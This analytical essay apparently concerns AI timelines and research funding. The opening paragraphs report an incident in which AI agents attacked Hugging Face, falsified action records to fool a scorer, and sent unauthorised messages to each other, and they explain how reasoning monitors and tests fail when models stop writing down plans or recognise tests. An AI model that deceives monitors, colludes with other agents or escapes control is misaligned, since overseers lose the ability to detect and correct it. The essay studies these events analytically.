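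OpenAI's new safeguards could fail in a similar way. The company relies heavily on programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But these monitors work best when models write down what they are doing. METR found that agents were already trying to falsify records of their actions to fool the scorer, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small, obvious fakes. A model that falsified its records well, or stopped writing down its plans, would be much harder to monitor.

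People who expect continuity can point to precursors of the attack. Agents left messages for each other in training as early as 12 May, and OpenAI found that severe cases of unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run. This suggests that someone measuring the right things in May could have foreseen trouble, though perhaps not on this scale. On 11 July, after one agent had shown that it could get in, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours, which a test of a single agent could not have revealed.

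Both sides may be right, because a steady improvement in skill can produce a sudden change in results. Suppose a break-out takes ten steps and an agent must succeed at every one. With a 50% chance at each step, it will get out about once in 1,000 attempts, at 80% about once in nine, and at 90% about once in three. Researchers who count only complete break-outs will see almost none and then many, while those who measure each step will see gradual progress and have some warning.

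Researchers' statements suggest they are unsure whether findings about today's models will hold for later ones. OpenAI is training its next models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents. This assumes that the lessons of the July incident will still apply, but OpenAI also warns that "future incidents may not resemble this one". Amodei compared the models of 2023 to bacteria, which implies that researchers can learn about dangerous behaviour only from models capable enough to show it.

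A successful advance prediction would be convincing evidence of continuity. Researchers could use existing models to predict how often the next one will cheat on a fixed set of tasks, publish the figure before training starts, and see whether it holds for several generations. It would also help if a safeguard developed on one model worked on the next without changes. OpenAI's evidence of gradual increases is weaker because the company found them after the attack, using monitors it had improved with hindsight.

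A later model could show a sharp rise in some misbehaviour that monitors could not have foreseen from earlier models. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that investigators of such incidents ask whether the behaviour emerged suddenly and whether they can trace it to particular training runs. If outside investigators repeatedly found sudden changes with no precursors, studying today's models would be a poor way to prepare for later ones.

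Studying test recognition requires a different experiment, in which researchers weaken the internal signal that distinguishes tests from real use and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which changing such signals altered behaviour relevant to safety, so ordinary tests of those models may have been misleading. If more capable models recognised tests just as easily but behaved the same with the signal weakened, there would be much less reason to worry about test recognition. A more direct check would be to compare how often a model misbehaves in tests and after release.

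## How should effort be divided when the pace of AI is uncertain?

Funders and researchers must choose projects before they know which forecast is right. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, projects that need a decade will finish too late. If it takes decades, people who prepared only for an early arrival will have neglected slow work that could have helped more. The choice depends on how likely an early arrival is and how much anyone could achieve in each case.

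### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. Suppose transformative AI arrives early with probability *p* and late with probability 1 − *p*. A funder spends a share *x* of the budget on work aimed at the early case and the rest on work aimed at the late case. Returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of effort adds the same amount of value, and the first million dollars does far more good than the tenth. The weights *a* and *b* measure how much effort can achieve in the early and late cases. The expected value of the whole budget is

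*pa* ln(*x*) + (1 − *p*)*b* ln(1 − *x*)

At the best split, moving another dollar from one case to the other gains nothing. That happens when *pa*/*x* equals (1 − *p*)*b*/(1 − *x*), which gives

*x* = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

If an early arrival has probability *p* = 0.2, and effort has weight *a* = 3 in the early case and *b* = 1 otherwise, the best share of the budget for the early case is 0.6/1.4, or about 43%. The share is higher than the probability because effort counts for three times as much in the early case. With equal weights, the share would be 20%, the same as the probability.

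| Probability of early arrival | Best early share, equal weights | Best early share, *a* = 3 and *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% |
| 10% | 10% | 25% |
| 20% | 20% | 43% |
| 30% | 30% | 56% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |

Small mistakes do little harm in this model. If the best share is 43%, spending 33% or 53% is about as bad as losing 2% of the budget, while spending 5% is as bad as losing nearly half. Even people who strongly disagree could accept a compromise. With *a* = 3, someone who puts *p* at 50% would choose a share of 75%, and someone who puts it at 5% would choose 14%. If they settled on 43%, each would think the compromise wasted a little less than a fifth of the budget.

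This result depends partly on the assumption of logarithmic returns, which makes the first dollar spent on each case so valuable that the formula always allocates some money to both. Anyone who thinks that an early arrival would be hopeless, or that a late one would go well without help, has reason to reject that assumption.

The model also leaves out work that helps in both cases. At the best split, another dollar of work specialised for the early case has the same expected value as another dollar specialised for the late case. A project that does 60% as much good in each case as a project specialised for that case is therefore worth 1.2 specialised projects. Better government expertise in AI could easily meet that standard. Many studies of deployed systems could too, since a trial of how much AI helps programmers improves forecasts and also helps employers today.

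People also differ in what they can do. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests that people at leading AI companies or in key government posts should concentrate on scenarios where advanced AI arrives very early, and high-school students on scenarios where it arrives later, even if they all agree about the probabilities. A funder can hire different people for each scenario, but one researcher can't easily divide a career by a formula's exact percentages.

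Delaney points out that it is easier to switch from preparing for an early arrival to preparing for a late one than the reverse, because a late arrival leaves time to make a new plan. That is a reason to start with more work for an early arrival than the formula gives. But some work, such as building a movement or negotiating an international agreement in stages, takes years whatever its budget, so a funder who delays it can't make up the lost time by spending the saved money later.

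### Should early arrival get extra weight?

Much of the published argument is about *a*, the weight on the early case. The blog post *Timelines to what?* argues for a high weight. If transformative AI arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on its risks, so each person's contribution matters more. People preparing for an early arrival can also target their work more precisely, because they probably know which companies will build the technology, roughly how, and which politicians will be in office.

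The post starts with an estimate of when people will make the most important decisions about AI. Ryan Greenblatt endorsed this estimate in conversation. The post then multiplies the share for each period by a guess at how much more or less a person can achieve if the decisions come in that period, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Multiplier | Share after weighting |
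|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

This calculation is the same as in the simple model, but with four cases instead of two. The post applies it to someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make each later year of work 40% more effective until 2036. Counting only the decisions, the degree is slightly better, with a score of 63 (1.4 times the 45% of decisions made from 2029 to 2036) compared with 60 for starting work at once. After the weighting, the degree is much worse, with a score of about 60 compared with 87 for starting at once.

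The result depends on the multipliers, which come from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question. According to the post, they may be "totally wrong". Halving the multiplier for the years before 2029 would reduce that period's share from 44% to 28%.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, is the fullest published reply. It compares three possible dates for the full automation of AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. With more time, people trying to reduce the risks could raise more money, train more researchers and understand the problem better. They could probably also make better use of large donations, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years.

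Forethought adds that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to be good. Two of its researchers each estimated how good that future would be if the AI transition came in 2027, 2035 or 2045. Both gave the highest value to 2035, at about 1.3 and 1.5 times their values for 2027. They thought a sudden transition in 2027 would make it easier for a few people to seize power, while a transition in 2045 would be more likely to leave an authoritarian government in the lead.

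If a multiplier of 3 ignores this difference, correcting for it means dividing by 1.3 or 1.5, which lowers *a* to roughly 2.3 or 2. With *p* at 20%, the best early share then falls from 43% to between 33% and 37%. So even if Forethought is right, a funder should give the early case much more than 20%.

These estimates are fragile. One researcher put the chance that people with good enough values would be in charge after a 2027 transition at 57%, and the other at 16%. Forethought admits that its researchers could have reached a different ranking on another day. Its practical advice is more useful than its numbers. People who already know the field and can start work now should probably focus on an early arrival, and funders should focus on one closer to 2035. People trying to improve the long-run future, rather than prevent a takeover, should tentatively plan for even later dates.

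Two people can also agree on *p* and draw opposite conclusions because one is more pessimistic. Delaney explains that someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely may expect most of the danger to come from AI arriving unusually early, and so prepare for that. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very likely may believe that humanity will survive only if AI arrives late, and so put more effort into that case. Delaney slightly favors preparing for early arrival and suggests that people plan for the date by which they think AI has a 30% chance of arriving.

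The philosopher Toby Ord defends slow projects in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He thinks there is about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, the same *p* as in the example above. A book takes about five years to write, publish and have an effect, so he would reduce its expected value by only a fifth. That isn't enough to rule out a project that would otherwise do several times as much good as the alternatives. He recalls that a decade ago one researcher was trying to found the field of AI governance, and governments now compete to hire its specialists.

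Ord accepts that work done now may deserve extra weight because so few people are doing it. He advises governments, academics and civil society to prepare more for an early arrival of transformative AI, but suspects that people who already specialise in AI risk may neglect work that takes five years or more. In an August 2026 conversation with Wiblin, he gave the same advice to governments, although his median date for transformative AI was still 2038.

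Ord is right to advise the two groups differently, because the best next step depends on what everyone else is doing. If 60% of effort already goes to the early case and the best share is 43%, the next dollar should go to the late case. But Ord isn't sure how the specialists divide their effort, and Delaney suggests that someone should find out. Until then, a donor with a precise estimate of the ideal split still won't know which case to fund.

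### What the rival forecasters agreed on

Work that helps whether AI advances quickly or slowly is easier to find when people who disagree about the future say what they would both support. The *AI 2027* team and the two researchers behind *AI as Normal Technology* did this in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025. The statement grew out of a workshop that July, where people from both sides spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

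They agreed that AI companies should have to disclose their safety measures, let independent auditors examine their systems and protect whistleblowers. They wanted governments to hire enough technical experts to follow both what AI can do and how it spreads. They agreed that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making. They all thought that a secret, rapid increase in AI capabilities would be dangerous, and that the spread of useful AI products through the economy was generally good.

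The three *AI 2027* forecasters disagreed with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They all thought AI would be a fairly normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it arrived within the next decade. The three forecasters gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect companies to create strong AGI in a laboratory, because they thought it would have to learn from the real world, which takes time. They expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

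The two teams also disagreed about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor thought controls around AI systems would help manage the effects of deploying them. The *AI 2027* team agreed for weaker systems, but expected such controls to fail against AI much more capable than people, so giving that AI the right goals would be essential.

The shared proposals are good candidates for funding, but the teams did not rank them or say how much to spend. Their joint essay supports both audits and government expertise, for example, so it would be of little help to a government with money for only one of them.

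### Testing the shared predictions

The teams also made predictions, some of which already look doubtful. One was that before strong AGI, AI "won't be capable of operating autonomously for long periods", but the teams did not define "long" or "autonomously".

If the prediction is about how long AI can work without people, it has already failed. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face worked for days with little supervision. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. If they all ran throughout, their combined running time was about 100 years.

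The prediction has held up better as a claim about dependable work. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Employers mostly need agents that finish the right job, which is a different ability from running for a long time.

The teams made a related prediction that automating part of AI research would speed up progress, but not dramatically, because some other part of the work would limit the pace. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. This prediction is also hard to grade, because people can disagree about whether a doubling is "dramatic".

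The teams also expected that in early 2029 AI would "not be able to independently discover new science". If AI can already do this, the forecast is probably wrong, since AI is unlikely to lose the ability by then. Most of the evidence on whether it can comes from mathematics.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every manuscript came from one agent answering one prompt, which would mean the model worked with very little human guidance. But OpenAI did not release the prompts, and the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat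 the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts for errors in less than a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI later corrected others whose errors had invalidated their conclusions. By 29 November, about 42% of the main results had computer-checked proofs in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without a Lean version contain errors, possibly serious ones.

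News reports conflict on whether outside experts have approved the results. Engadget reported that OpenAI's new advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed them, while International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the group had not endorsed them. The second account is more plausible, since the group advised on how to publish the work and careful review of major results can take years. One manuscript claims to prove a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, a number theorist said that the proof had made his own work easier but that he wasn't sure anyone understood it.

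Even when a result has a Lean proof, the accompanying paper may contain a different argument. In September OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes solution it presented in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the paper and the proof do not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, so the mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. But people who want to understand the solution may be studying the wrong argument.

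The best-checked result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the nonprofit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and had "full confidence" in the proof. But Claude worked less independently on this result. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpoge spent months guiding Claude, although he credits it with ideas beyond his own expertise.

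The Riemann proof relied heavily on an expert and has been well checked. OpenAI's manuscripts seem to have needed much less human help, but they have been only partly checked. People still chose the problems in at least some cases. OpenAI says it tried its model on the most famous problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Several mathematicians suspect that the model itself generated some of the more obscure questions in the October release, Infobae reports, and OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked.

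For mathematics, the prediction has probably failed already, more than two years before its date. There are hundreds of results, and about 42% of the main ones have a Lean proof, so it would be surprising if none were both correct and found without human help. If "independently" also means choosing the question, there isn't enough evidence to say whether the prediction has failed. It may yet hold for sciences that need experiments, since a computer can check a proof but can't tell whether a drug works. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Similarly, nobody on the two teams would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

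Both teams made these predictions, so neither can claim to have been right. But the errors are in the direction that the *AI 2027* team would expect, which is a reason to raise *p*, though not by much. The mathematical results don't show how quickly AI can learn from the real world or how quickly hospitals and firms will adopt it, and these are the steps where Narayanan and Kapoor expect delays.

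### Ways of working together

*Bridging the Gap* (2021), by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, proposed that people worried about present AI and people worried about future AI should seek an "incompletely theorized agreement". The term comes from law and means that people agree on what to do but have different reasons for doing it. One person might want a law protecting whistleblowers because it would help expose biased software, and another because it would help expose a dangerous experiment. Both can support the law without agreeing on which problem is worse.

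The 2025 joint statement is the clearest example of such an agreement, though it doesn't mention Stix and Maas, so it can't be counted as a result of their paper. Their approach works best for policies that require little compromise from either side. It helps less with open-weight models, for example, where people's different reasons lead them to want different laws. Such an agreement may also fail when circumstances change. If AI companies began to automate most of their research, one side might want to stop them while the other still wanted only better audits.

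Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The first full edition, published in January 2025, reviewed evidence on present harms, such as bias and fraud, and on possible future dangers, such as people losing control of AI. Having both kinds of research in one document gives officials a common starting point. But the report summarises evidence and does not recommend policies, so governments still have to decide for themselves how to divide their money. Much of the research it can draw on also concerns models that companies have since replaced.

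Shared indicators could do more to settle the dispute. The two teams said at the end of their statement that they were developing measures to show which future was approaching, but they did not name any. The table below lists four possible indicators, based on the two forecasts and the evidence so far.

| Indicator | Expected if *AI 2027* is closer | Expected if *AI as Normal Technology* is closer | Reading in late 2026 |
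|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress inside AI companies | Keeps accelerating | Soon levels off | About twice the earlier pace at Anthropic |
| Real research tasks that agents finish alone | Share rises quickly, even for long tasks | Share stays far behind benchmark scores | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI |
| Research judgement | Improves soon after programming does | Stays weak for years | METR found no useful AI-designed evaluations |
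| Adoption in hospitals, law firms and factories | Possibly slow until AI research is automated | Slow throughout | Too early to tell |

Adoption is a poor early test, because both sides could expect it to be slow for the next few years. Research judgement is probably the best of the four, because *AI 2027* depends on AI acquiring it soon and outsiders can test for it with released models. The first two indicators rely on records that AI companies control, so testing them would require the kind of continuous outside access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to evaluators. All four require studying existing systems, so researchers who study deployed systems have a large part in deciding which forecast to believe.

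Indicators help only if people agree beforehand on what would count as failure. Otherwise each side can explain away a bad result, as both could now do by disputing what "long periods" and "independently" mean. Each team could say, for example, what share of week-long research tasks AI would have to finish alone by the end of 2027 to change the team's mind, and by how much. Funders could then tie their budgets to the results. In the simple model, with *a* = 3, a result that raised *p* from 20% to 30% would raise the best early share from 43% to 56%. A funder who ignored that change would lose only about as much as by wasting 3% or 4% of the budget, so it makes sense to move new money first and let people in the middle of long projects continue.
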